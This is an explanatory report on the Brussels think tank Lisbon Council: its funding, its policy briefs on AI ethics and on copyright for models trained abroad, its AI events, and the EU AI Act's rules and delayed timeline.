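# The Lisbon Council on the EU AI Act and AI governance

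## What is the Lisbon Council, and which EU rules was it responding to?

The Lisbon Council is a think tank in Brussels that works on innovation and European competitiveness. Paul Hofheinz and Ann Mettler founded it in 2003. Its name refers to the Lisbon Strategy, which EU governments adopted in 2000 to make the EU the world's most competitive knowledge economy by 2010. Artificial intelligence is one of the think tank's themes, alongside startups, skills, digital government, energy data and cities.

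Hofheinz, an American, co-founded the Lisbon Council out of a passion for European unity and closer transatlantic ties, according to Marshall and Lewis (2025) in *PPI Statement on Passing of Paul Hofheinz*. The two lead the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that worked with him for 15 years. He was still president when he died, and the Lisbon Council announced his death in April 2025. The next month, its board promoted David Osimo from director of research to executive director, and Tjark de Lange, an entrepreneur who was already treasurer, became president. *New Leadership, Same Values* (2025), the Lisbon Council's announcement of the changes, also calls de Lange a co-founder, which makes three founders by the organisation's own count. Osimo runs strategy, research and finances, while de Lange leads the board. The Lisbon Council published one of its policy briefs on AI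 in 2018, under Hofheinz, and another in June 2025, a few weeks after Osimo took over.

### How it works and who pays for it

A policy brief is a short paper with recommendations, usually under a named author. In the EU Transparency Register, a public database of organisations that try to influence EU policy, the Lisbon Council states that its analysts' views are independent and may or may not match those of its other associates. LobbyFacts' *The Lisbon Council for Economic Competitiveness and Social Renewal asbl* reproduces that entry. By this rule, a brief expresses its author's views. But the Lisbon Council's *Newsletter Vol. 22 No.1* (2025) presents the 2025 brief, by the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais, as a policy brief "by the Lisbon Council". The organisation seems willing to take credit for a brief, but that doesn't mean it endorses every argument in it.

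Most of the Lisbon Council's policy activity in Brussels consists of events, usually high-level roundtables where invited officials, company executives and researchers talk, sometimes over breakfast or lunch. It also holds larger summits. For the Scaling Europe Summit of 2025, it worked with the payments company Stripe, one of its funders, and invited 180 entrepreneurs, policymakers and analysts. Stripe's president spoke, and the Lisbon Council launched a policy brief on startups and regulation there. The newsletters mostly record who came and what the subject was, and seldom what anyone concluded, so readers can tell from an event what the Lisbon Council thought worth discussing but can infer little about its views.

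The third line of work, and by far the largest by money, is research under EU grants. The Lisbon Council's *Newsletter Vol. 23 No.1* (2026) reports "more than 25" consortia, with more than 30 researchers and projects in 14 European countries. Both 2025 newsletters give the same figures in the same words, so this is probably a standing description rather than a fresh count. Subjects range from public libraries to anti-corruption data. The projects use AI mainly as a tool. In June 2025, for example, one consortium simulated a large wildfire in Sardinia to test AI-enabled equipment for emergency crews. None of the projects that the newsletters describe is mainly about how to regulate AI.

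The audited accounts in the Lisbon Council's *Financial Report 2024* (2025) divide its income as follows.

| Income | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | €1,806,988 | €2,505,755 |
| Donations | €310,305 | €489,383 |
| Research | €192,034 | €179,254 |
| Total | €2,309,327 | €3,174,392 |

Almost all of the Lisbon Council's grant money in 2023 came from the EU. The register entry for that year lists €1,722,700 from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, €50,000 from the Connecting Europe Facility and €30,000 from the Digital Europe Programme. These grants total €1,802,700, which is within €5,000 of the grants figure in the accounts and makes up 78% of the year's income. LobbyFacts lists the Horizon Europe amount twice, but it must be a single sum, because counting it twice would exceed the organisation's total income for the year.

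The Lisbon Council states on its *Meet the Secretariat and Fellows* page that projects supported by the European Commission, the EU's executive, and Horizon Europe accounted for "roughly two-thirds" of its activities in 2024-2025. It gave the same share for 2021-2022 on an earlier page. This is lower than the 78% in its accounts, but that figure is a share of income rather than activities, so they can both be right.

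In its financial report, the Lisbon Council thanks Amazon, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, the market research firm IDC, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and Stripe for support and collaboration in 2023 and 2024, but neither the accounts nor the register entry lists an amount for any of them. If the 2024 grants were as purely European as those of 2023, companies gave at most the combined total of the donations and research lines, about €669,000 or 21% of income. The true figure may well be lower, because the organisation also mentions donations from unnamed foundations and does not disclose who paid for the research. Donations grew by 58% in a year, compared with 37% for total income.

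Several of these companies, including Google, Meta and Amazon, build general-purpose AI models and therefore have duties under the AI Act. That is a reason to read the Lisbon Council's AI work with its funding in mind, but it is not evidence that any company shaped that work. The organisation's list of supporters carries a disclaimer that their support does not amount to endorsement of its statements. This leaves open whether donors influence the choice of topics or guests. In the register, the organisation states that it represents no outside interest and sets aside no money for lobbying.

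The register also lists the Lisbon Council's meetings with senior Commission staff. LobbyFacts counts 20 between December 2014 and August 2023, on subjects such as startups, digital government, copyright and the digital single market. The Lisbon Council includes artificial intelligence among the EU files it declares an interest in, but none of the 20 subject lines mentions it. The list leaves out meetings with lower-level officials, so the organisation may still have raised AI with the Commission.

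### The rules, from the 2018 strategy to the 2026 delay

The Commission published its first AI strategy on 25 April 2018. It was a non-binding policy paper that combined more investment in research and AI capacity with attention to the technology's social and economic effects. The Commission then agreed a coordinated plan with national governments and set up a group of outside experts, who published voluntary guidelines for trustworthy AI in April 2019. The guidelines had seven headings, including human oversight, technical robustness and privacy, and came with a checklist for companies.

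More than 350 organisations tried the checklist in the second half of 2019. The European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reported from this trial that existing law already covered some of the seven requirements but, in many sectors, did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. Much of what the AI Act now requires of high-risk systems stems from that gap.

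The Commission's White Paper of 19 February 2020 had two halves. One half, the "ecosystem of excellence", set out ways to get more AI built and used in Europe, including a research partnership with industry, a programme to help public bodies buy AI systems, and a proposed budget of more than €4 billion for computing, data and cloud infrastructure. The other, the "ecosystem of trust", set out options for regulation.

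The Commission connected the two halves by arguing that lack of trust was a main reason why people and firms were slow to take up AI, so clear rules would speed adoption. It also feared that without an EU law each country would write its own. Malta already had a voluntary certification system, and a German government commission had called for five levels of regulation, from none at all to a complete ban. For a think tank devoted to competitiveness, the claim that clear rules would speed adoption is the most important to test, because if it is wrong, the trust half works against the excellence half.

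To keep the burden in proportion, the Commission chose a risk-based approach, in which the weight of the rules depends on how much harm a use of AI could do. An application would count as high-risk if it passed both parts of a test:

1. It belongs to a sector where significant risks are likely. The law would list these sectors exhaustively; the White Paper's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector.
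2. The particular use within that sector is itself likely to create significant risks, for instance of injury or of serious effects on a person's legal rights.

Software that schedules hospital appointments meets the first part but not the second, so the new duties would not have applied to it. Recruitment and other decisions affecting workers' rights would always count as high-risk, whatever the sector, as would remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a public square. Wahl (2020) reported in *Commission: White Paper on AI* that the Commission planned only a voluntary label for uses that were not high-risk.

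A bank's credit-scoring system shows where this test was weak. Such a system estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, and a low score can keep someone from getting a home. The system would easily have met the second part of the test. But finance was not among the example sectors, and the Commission only left open the possibility of adding other uses that affect consumers, so a bank in 2020 could not have known whether the rules would apply to it.

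The Commission's April 2021 proposal for a regulation removed that doubt. It dropped the sector test for stand-alone systems and instead listed the high-risk uses, including credit scoring, in an annex. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added them during the negotiations, as systems such as ChatGPT came into wide use.

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets four levels of risk. It bans practices at the highest level. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine of these, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and scraping the internet to build face-recognition databases. Most of the Act's duties apply to the second level, high-risk systems. Limited-risk systems mainly have to be open about what they are, so a chatbot must let people know that they are talking to a machine. Everything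 else, such as a spam filter, has no new duties of this kind.

Credit scoring of individuals is in the second of these levels. Suppose a bank buys its scoring system from a software company. The company is the "provider" and has the longer list of duties, which FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, summarises. It needs a risk management system to work out how the product could harm applicants (by marking down one ethnic group, say), reduce that risk and keep checking. It also needs a quality management system and technical documentation. The software must log its operation automatically, so that somebody can later trace how a refusal came about. It must be accurate enough for its purpose, and a person must be able to oversee and overrule it. Before the sale, the company must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that all this is in place. Under the 2024 text, the provider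 of a credit-scoring system carries out that check itself, without an outside inspector.

The bank, as "deployer", has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent staff in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it uses the system. Before first use, it must also assess the system's likely effect on people's fundamental rights. A bank that builds its own system has the provider's duties as well.

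General-purpose AI models fit badly into this scheme because a model that can write code, summarise medical notes and draft loan letters has no single use to classify. The Act therefore regulates their providers separately. Every provider must document the model, give information to the companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets out one way to comply. The Lisbon Council's 2025 brief deals with the copyright duty.

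According to the law firm CMS, the Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce the model rules until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to restrict the model or take it off the EU market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office does this work, and the Digital Omnibus has since widened its enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

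The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise them. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these duties in a package that Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) described as a plan to simplify the EU's digital rules. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The National Law Review, a legal news site, rightly warned companies against reading it as a general pause, since it also added the ninth ban, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. That ban took effect in December 2026.

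The AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. So in December 2026 the developer of a large language model can already be fined, while the bank has another year before the Act's duties apply to its credit scores. Data-protection and anti-discrimination law already apply to those scores.

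## What did its policy briefs argue about AI?

In May 2018, a month after the Commission published its first AI strategy, the Lisbon Council released *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief by its president (Hofheinz, 2018). The brief drew on 18 months of roundtables and a visit to Google's AI laboratory in Zurich, whose researchers Hofheinz thanked. Critics such as the mathematician Cathy O'Neil were warning that algorithms would repeat human prejudice, which Hofheinz thought was a misperception. He argued that people choose what result an algorithm maximises, so they can set it to discriminate less than human decision-makers do.

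One of his examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its programmers gave it the goal of winning, and it worked out how to win on its own. Another is Google Assistant, which had a friendly scripted reply for anyone who asked whether it liked gay people. The script is weak evidence because it shows only that programmers can override a system on a question they anticipated.

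Later research supports Hofheinz's view that the goal matters. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that picked US patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those picked from 17.7% to 46.5%.

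Hofheinz also claims that results depend more on the chosen goal than on the data, which is harder to defend. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's" after being trained on a decade of mostly male CVs. Its developers only wanted to find good engineers, and the bias came from the data.

### The loan example

Hofheinz's main example is a bank that uses a credit score to decide who gets a loan. The score may draw on age, loan history, occupation and even, according to a data scientist he heard in Tallinn, whether the applicant lives by a lake. He says the threshold for approval matters more than these inputs. The bank could set it to make as many correct decisions as possible, to aim for equal approval rates across groups (demographic parity), or to try to combine the two.

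This is right so far, but Hofheinz then recommends "equal opportunity" and describes it as an outcome in which one group's applicants "receive as many loans as applicants in another group". That is demographic parity again, at least when the groups are the same size. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which he cites, uses the term to mean equal approval rates among applicants who would repay.

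To illustrate the difference, suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 60 in group A would repay but only 40 in group B. The bank has an imperfect score and enough money for 100 loans.

| Rule | Loans to A | Loans to B | Loans to A's 60 repayers | Loans to B's 40 repayers | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 60 | 40 | 48 (80%) | 32 (80%) | 20 |
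| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 42 (70%) | 36 (90%) | 22 |

Under equal opportunity, reliable applicants have the same chance of getting a loan in either group, but group A gets 50% more loans than group B. Demographic parity closes that gap by moving ten loans from A to B. Reliable applicants from A are then less likely to get a loan than those from B, and two more borrowers default. A bank that followed Hofheinz's description would achieve demographic parity while believing it had achieved equal opportunity.

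This confusion could cost a lender money. Using US credit scores, Hardt and colleagues calculated that a lender would keep about 93% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity and about 70% under demographic parity. In a footnote, Hofheinz credits them with showing that a bank can pursue loan success and gender balance together and get a better result than from either alone. They actually showed how to find the most profitable thresholds that satisfy a given fairness rule, and adding a rule can't raise the maximum profit.

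Two groups of researchers had already identified a deeper problem when Hofheinz wrote. In the equal-opportunity row, 80% of borrowers repay in both groups, so an approval implies the same chance of repayment in either group. But among applicants who would default, the bank lends to 12 of 40 in group A (30%) and only 8 of 60 in group B (13%), so those in group A are more than twice as likely to get a loan.

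Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that no choice of thresholds can remove all such gaps. In terms of the loan example, let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *v* the share of its borrowers who do repay, *t* the share of its reliable applicants who get a loan, and *f* the share of its unreliable applicants who get one. Then

*f* = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

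For group A this gives 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.30, and for group B 0.8 × 0.67 × 0.25 = 0.13. If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, *f* has to differ too, as long as some borrowers default. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. The only exceptions are perfect prediction and groups with identical repayment rates.

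Hofheinz's central claim still holds, because people do choose the goal. But he is too optimistic when he writes as if a society that agreed on non-discrimination, inclusion and fairness could leave all three to an algorithm. That society would still have to decide which kind of unfairness to accept. The AI Act doesn't settle this either, because it imposes a duty to reduce bias without specifying a measure of fairness.

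### Four principles and seven recommendations

Hofheinz's four principles are partly observations. Humans are still in charge of AI, he writes, and both good and bad people will use it. The remedy is a broad public discussion about values, including a better legal definition of fairness if legislators want to regulate it. That discussion has already begun, with results he finds "far from optimal". He wanted the debate to move on from how to regulate AI to which values it should serve, though he also praised the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, as visionary. His seven recommendations are more concrete:

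1. Governments should lead, as the Commission had begun to do with its strategy, and civil society should work on solutions as well as raise concerns.
2. Regulators should not try to pry open "black boxes", systems whose inner workings nobody can follow.
3. Users of algorithms should monitor the results constantly.
4. Owners and operators should carry the legal liability.
5. Firms and policymakers should know what each algorithm optimises.
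6. Technical bodies and international organisations should write standards and codes of conduct.
7. Social media platforms should verify who posts, and above all who places political advertising.

He calls opening black boxes "a fool's errand", because often even the programmers don't know how a system reached its conclusion. The AI Act goes further than he wanted, but it doesn't require anyone to explain every step inside a neural network. The technical documentation of a high-risk system must set out its general logic and what its provider designed it to optimise, which is close to his fifth recommendation. The bank's staff must also be able to interpret the output. Authorities can demand source code, but only after other checks have proved insufficient.

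Hofheinz also says that a bank should give a rejected applicant a "full explanation", which is difficult without opening the black box. The EU Court of Justice took a middle position in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that a company must tell the person which of their data it used and how, in terms they can understand, and that handing over a formula is not enough. The ruling rightly requires more than statistics on outcomes, because a rejected applicant learns very little from hearing that approval rates were equal last quarter.

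Hofheinz's proposal for monitoring has held up better. He suggests written check-ups every year, every quarter or even in real time, and compares them to a firm's accounts, which give early warning of trouble. The AI Act likewise requires providers to collect data on how a high-risk system performs after it is sold. The comparison with accounts breaks down because outside auditors examine those against common standards, and Hofheinz names no equivalent for algorithms. Under the Act, the provider of a credit-scoring system checks its own compliance, which is closer to internal bookkeeping.

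He rejects any attempt to make an algorithm legally responsible, which the European Parliament had suggested for advanced robots in 2017. The EU did not pursue that idea, but it has placed more liability on makers than his phrase "owners and operators" suggests. From 9 December 2026, under the revised Product Liability Directive, software makers are liable for defects that cause injury, property damage or loss of data, even if nobody proves fault. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a wrongly refused loan. The Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 that might have helped a person refused a loan this way, but withdrew them in 2025.

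### Copyright and models trained abroad

*Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025), the June 2025 brief, is about the much narrower question of whether a company can offer a model in the EU that it trained lawfully elsewhere, if EU law would have forbidden some of the copying. Quintais teaches at the University of Amsterdam and is a senior fellow at the Lisbon Council. Meta and Google supported the project, and both stand to gain if the answer is yes. Quintais states that he worked in academic independence. He had already called the question "particularly controversial" in a Wolters Kluwer blog post, also titled *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*.

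Training a model starts with copying, and copying a protected work normally requires permission. The 2019 Copyright Directive makes an exception for text and data mining, which it defines broadly as automated analysis that produces information such as patterns and trends. Its Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine works for any purpose if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. For material on the open web, the opt-out has to be machine-readable.

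A common way to keep crawlers out is robots.txt, a small file listing the parts of a website they should avoid. Suppose a Lisbon newspaper uses one to exclude AI crawlers. If a developer then copies the newspaper's articles in Paris to train a commercial model, it can't rely on Article 4 and needs a licence.

Much of this remains unsettled. Some scholars deny that training a generative model is text and data mining. A robots.txt file protects a photograph on the photographer's own site but not copies that others post elsewhere. Quintais doubts that a sentence in a website's terms and conditions counts as an opt-out for material on the open web.

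Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act builds on the opt-out by requiring providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy that covers finding and respecting opt-outs with state-of-the-art technology. It does not mention training abroad, but Recital 106 does. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before a law's articles that explain its purpose. This one says that every provider that puts a model on the EU market should meet the duty wherever the copying took place, so that nobody profits from lower standards elsewhere. *All AIs on the EU* (2025), an article on the Act's copyright rules, also notes this mismatch between the recital and Article 53.

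Quintais argues that the recital conflicts with territoriality, the principle that a country's copyright law governs only acts on its own territory. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Alexander Peukert, in which a company does all its copying in Japan, where the rules are more permissive, and then offers the model in the EU. A European rightsholder who had opted out, such as the Lisbon newspaper, sues. It is uncertain whether an EU court could hear the case. If it did, it would apply Japanese law to the copying, and the newspaper would probably lose.

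Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Because that law does not govern copying in Japan, he concludes that the company has broken no rule that its policy had to cover. He also argues that a recital can help to interpret an article but is not binding and cannot add a duty that the article lacks.

Quintais also rejects two ways around the problem. Some scholars would apply EU law whenever a crawler copies from a server in the EU, but websites often store copies on servers around the world, and the Court of Justice has refused to base jurisdiction on a server of "uncertain location". Others treat training and sale as one process with a link to the EU. He answers that copying works for training and marketing a finished model are separate acts under different rules.

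Quintais argues in the brief that recital 106 is not binding, but then writes that violating it would breach the AI Act and lead to administrative penalties. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the first. It makes more sense as a warning that if the Commission reads the recital into Article 53(1)(c), a provider could face a fine even where no rightsholder could win a copyright case.

He recommends bringing the AI Act into line with copyright law, including the rules on which country's law applies. In an interview with Preiss (2025), in *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality*, he said legislators could delete the recital when they next simplify the Act, or the Commission could clarify it in guidance. He doesn't tell developers to move abroad, since US courts are still working out how far "fair use" covers training, and it is hard to keep every act of copying outside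 the EU.

### The case for the recital

Defenders of recital 106 see it as a condition for entering the EU market. They compare a model maker to a toy maker in Japan, which has to meet EU safety rules to sell in Lisbon. The AI Act's binding Article 2 already covers providers from outside the EU. Without the recital, a developer in Paris must respect a newspaper's opt-out while a competitor copies the same articles in Japan and sells to the same customers. The opt-out is then of little use, because it stops only developers who stay in the EU.

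Territoriality alone doesn't defeat this argument, because the EU can make market access depend on conduct abroad. For example, it bars products grown on recently deforested land even where local law allowed the clearing. Quintais shows that legislators put the condition in a recital and left it out of the article, which is a strong objection to the drafting but a weaker one to the policy.

He adds that applying the rules abroad would bring creators no clear benefit, for instance in pay. An opt-out pays nobody directly, but he seems to overlook that it gives a publisher bargaining power, and more of it if the opt-out also binds developers abroad. On the day the brief came out, about a dozen creative-industry groups wrote to the European Parliament asking for stronger safeguards. According to Preiss, they argued that legislators had never designed the mining exceptions for use on this scale.

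### What has happened since

When Quintais wrote, the code of practice for general-purpose models was in its third draft, which had dropped earlier references to recital 106. He thought the remaining promises could be read as covering crawling anywhere or only within the EU. The final code, from July 2025, does not limit them to the EU, and signatories promise that their crawlers will obey robots.txt. Of the brief's two funders, Google signed and Meta refused. The dispute now matters less in practice for the companies that signed. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also intend to honour a common robots.txt signal against AI training.

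In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court addressed the question indirectly when it ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. It held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics and that the mining exception did not cover them. Quintais accepts that EU law governs the model and its later uses in the EU. If other courts follow Munich, training in Japan will not protect a model that has memorised European works and runs on European servers, though it would still protect one that learned from the newspaper's articles without storing them.

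The first generative AI case before the EU Court of Justice came from Hungary. The news website operator Like Company sued Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot, including a summary of an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026), the society, a group of scholars that includes Quintais, urged the Court to be cautious.

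On 3 November 2026 the Court's adviser on the case, Szpunar, recommended dismissing the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He added that the mining exception generally permits training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He discusses training outside the EU among the same hypothetical questions, and he reserves the right to refine his views on them. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. If they follow him, they will leave recital 106 undecided. But he finds that EU press publishers' rights can apply to the chatbot's answers consistently with territoriality, which fits Quintais's distinction between training a model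 and using it.

The review of the Copyright Directive, due in 2026, has not yet changed the opt-out. In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for EU copyright law to apply to every generative model on the EU market, wherever its provider trained it. The Lisbon Council then published another brief, *The Battle for Data*, this one funded by Meta alone. In it, the economist Biga (2026) defends the opt-out and warns against replacing it with compulsory licences. In his central scenario, keeping the opt-out would preserve €942 billion of potential additional EU output by 2035 that a licensing regime would forgo. Having no restrictions at all would bring €1.2 trillion. These projections span nearly a decade and depend heavily on how much licensing would slow AI down.

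Biga also warns that strict rules will drive developers to more permissive countries. The size of that risk depends on whether EU copyright duties apply to training done abroad, the question Quintais raised. If they don't, a developer can avoid them by training elsewhere and still sell to Europeans. Recital 106, if it holds, removes that advantage for models meant for the EU market.

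## Who spoke at its AI events, and what was said about innovation and competitiveness?

The Lisbon Council has published only a few briefs on AI, but it held at least 21 events that dealt with the subject between early 2018 and the end of 2025. Google staff opened many of them and Commission officials came to most, though few of the guests' opinions are on record.

### Ethics, then the law

Two of the events took place in the first half of 2018, around the time of Hofheinz's brief. Ben Gomes, Google's head of core search, explained the engineering problems of AI and speech recognition at a working lunch, according to the Lisbon Council's *Newsletter Vol.15, No.1* (2018). Andreas Schleicher, education director of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gave the keynote at a summit on AI, schools and the future of work.

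In November 2018 the Lisbon Council held a working breakfast on how to put ethical principles for AI into practice. Jen Gennai, Google's head of ethical machine learning, opened it by describing the AI principles Google had launched in June and its efforts to enforce them. The Lisbon Council's event page, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which shares its title with Hofheinz's brief, lists nine other guests, all from EU institutions. One was Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the expert group then drafting Europe's voluntary guidelines for trustworthy AI. Two came from the Commission's in-house think tank, which Lisbon Council co-founder Ann Mettler then ran. The page lists nobody from a university, a consumer group or a rival company who might have disputed Google's account.

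The May 2019 meeting discussed Hofheinz's question of whether algorithms trained on data can be fair or will only repeat human bias. Eve Andersson, a director of Google AI, opened with the company's research on fairness. Apart from Google and Lisbon Council staff, every listed guest worked for the Commission. The Lisbon Council's *Ethics in Machine-Learning and Artificial-Intelligence Decision Making* (2019) says such discussions "help to orient" the organisation's research agenda on AI. This is a rare acknowledgement that guests affect its work, though it concerns the choice of topics and not the conclusions.

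The Commission published its White Paper the following February, but neither the Lisbon Council's *Newsletter Vol. 17 No.1* (2020) nor its *Newsletter Vol. 17 No.2* (2020) lists a debate on it. The Lisbon Council spent much of that year on the pandemic, platform liability and the use of data in government. The closest event was a roundtable on machine learning in public services, where Annika Jacobsen, head of data mining at the Danish benefits agency, described how Denmark uses it to improve welfare services.

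In June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, the Lisbon Council held a roundtable on technology and climate change. John Platt, a Google scientist, opened it by outlining how machine learning could save energy. He described projects that could avoid 100 million tonnes of CO2. The Lisbon Council's *Machine Learning and Climate Change* (2021) compares this to about a year of Belgium's energy emissions. Axel Voss, a German centre-right member of the European Parliament, was among the guests.

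Voss returned in March 2022 to open "Regulating Innovation and Innovating Regulation", the only one of the 21 events mainly about how to write the AI Act. The Lisbon Council's *Newsletter Vol. 18 No.2* (2021) had advertised it as a look at the "do's and don'ts" of AI legislation. William Carter of Google, Alexandra Ebert of the Austrian startup MOSTLY AI and Andrew Wyckoff of the OECD also spoke, and the OECD brought slides on how to classify AI systems. Afterwards, the Lisbon Council listed no dos or don'ts but said solutions would come through dialogue, openness, analysis and an innovative approach to policymaking, a view that people on either side of the argument could accept.

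The Lisbon Council's page about the roundtable, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), calls Voss "a leading rapporteur" on the AI Act. A rapporteur drafts a parliamentary committee's text, but Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache wrote Parliament's lead report on the Act, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Voss was rapporteur for the opinion of the Legal Affairs Committee, which had exclusive powers over certain parts of the file, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Axel Voss expects intense discussions in European Parliament*. The 2021 newsletter wrongly describes Voss as chair of Parliament's special committee on AI. Tudorache was the chair, and Voss was the committee's rapporteur.

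At the roundtable, Voss presented his report for the special committee. It offered a roadmap to 2030 for closing the EU's gap in AI while protecting fundamental rights, and the committee adopted it that same month by 25 votes to two, according to Agence Europe's *Roadmap for artificial intelligence, Axel Voss’ report adopted in European Parliament committee*. His September opinion on the Act proposed exceptions for AI in research and for sales between businesses, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022). The final Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research but has no general exemption for sales between businesses.

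The Lisbon Council's *Newsletter Vol. 20 No. 1* (2023) lists no event on the AI Act for the first seven months of 2023, although Parliament settled its negotiating position that June. AI came up at an energy summit the Council held with Amazon Web Services. The speakers included Amazon's responsible-AI manager and two members of Parliament who had founded a centre-right initiative on AI for sustainability.

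### AI for scientists

In early 2024 the Lisbon Council turned to how people could use AI, beginning with scientists. In February it held a lunch with guests from Google, Bayer and the Commission, according to its *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2024). Joshua Parker, Nvidia's head of corporate sustainability, took part in two more events in April, one on AI in science and one on AI's energy use. At the energy lunch the Lisbon Council launched a report on sustainable computing, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Climate Change* (2024). It had announced a research project with Nvidia on the same subject the year before.

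Later that year it started the Science Salon, which it describes as its flagship initiative for the responsible uptake of AI in science. The series has had five sessions. According to the Lisbon Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2024), Zoubin Ghahramani and Joëlle Barral, both of the AI research laboratory Google DeepMind, gave the main presentations in Berlin and Amsterdam. In May 2025, their colleague Salvatore Scellato opened a dinner in Rome that Italian senators attended.

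Another DeepMind researcher, Sebastian Nowozin, opened the Brussels session in October 2025. He demonstrated AI Co-Scientist, which proposes research hypotheses, and AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms. Liviu Știrbăț, who heads the Commission's unit for AI in science, then presented RAISE, a new EU initiative to give scientists resources for AI. The Lisbon Council's *The Next Generation of AI Tools for Scientific Research* (2025) lists two guests who had worked on the AI Act: Gabriele Mazzini, who had led the drafting at the Commission, and Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser. The organisation doesn't report what either of them said.

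Jonathan Wareham, a professor at Esade Business School and senior fellow at the Lisbon Council, gave the lead presentation in Copenhagen the next month. His working paper presents scientific data as the main ingredient for breakthroughs like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and discusses how Europe can make better use of its own data. AlphaFold is a good example because it learned from protein structures that scientists had deposited in a public database over decades. The discussion then turned to collaboration, compatible data and funding, according to the Lisbon Council's *Reinventing Discovery with AI* (2025).

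### Adoption and competitiveness

"Carpe Diem", a roundtable in December 2024, was about getting European companies to use AI. David Abecassis of the consultancy Analysys Mason opened it with data on how companies use the technology and what holds them back. A Commission official and a Danish diplomat attended, but most of the named guests represented business, including retailers, Swedish employers and European technology firms.

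The only recorded opinion is that of Sandro Gozi, a liberal member of the European Parliament. He warned that regulation "could suffocate technological innovation" without accompanying investment and incentives, according to the Lisbon Council's *Newsletter Vol. 21 No.2* (2024). He also said that the digital world cannot be lawless. His remarks support simpler rules and more money, and can hardly be read as a case against the AI Act.

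In *Seizing Europe's Competitive Edge with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Lisbon Council introduced the debate by writing that only 8% of European businesses had adopted AI and that European investment was a tenth of the American level. It gave no source for either figure. The first matches a 2023 survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, of firms with at least ten employees. Eurostat's figure rose to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, so 8% is out of date, though the growth doesn't show that regulation is harmless. Eurostat counts a company as having adopted AI if it uses a single AI technology, so the 2025 figure doesn't mean that a fifth of firms depend on AI.

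The investment figure is harder to check because the Lisbon Council doesn't define it. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, put the US share of global funding for AI startups at 61% and the EU share at 6% in his 2024 report for the Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*. That is a tenfold gap, but only in startup funding. The two gaps call for different remedies. A Portuguese hotel can adopt an American chatbot without anyone investing in a European AI company, and more money for European startups won't by itself persuade the hotel to use AI.

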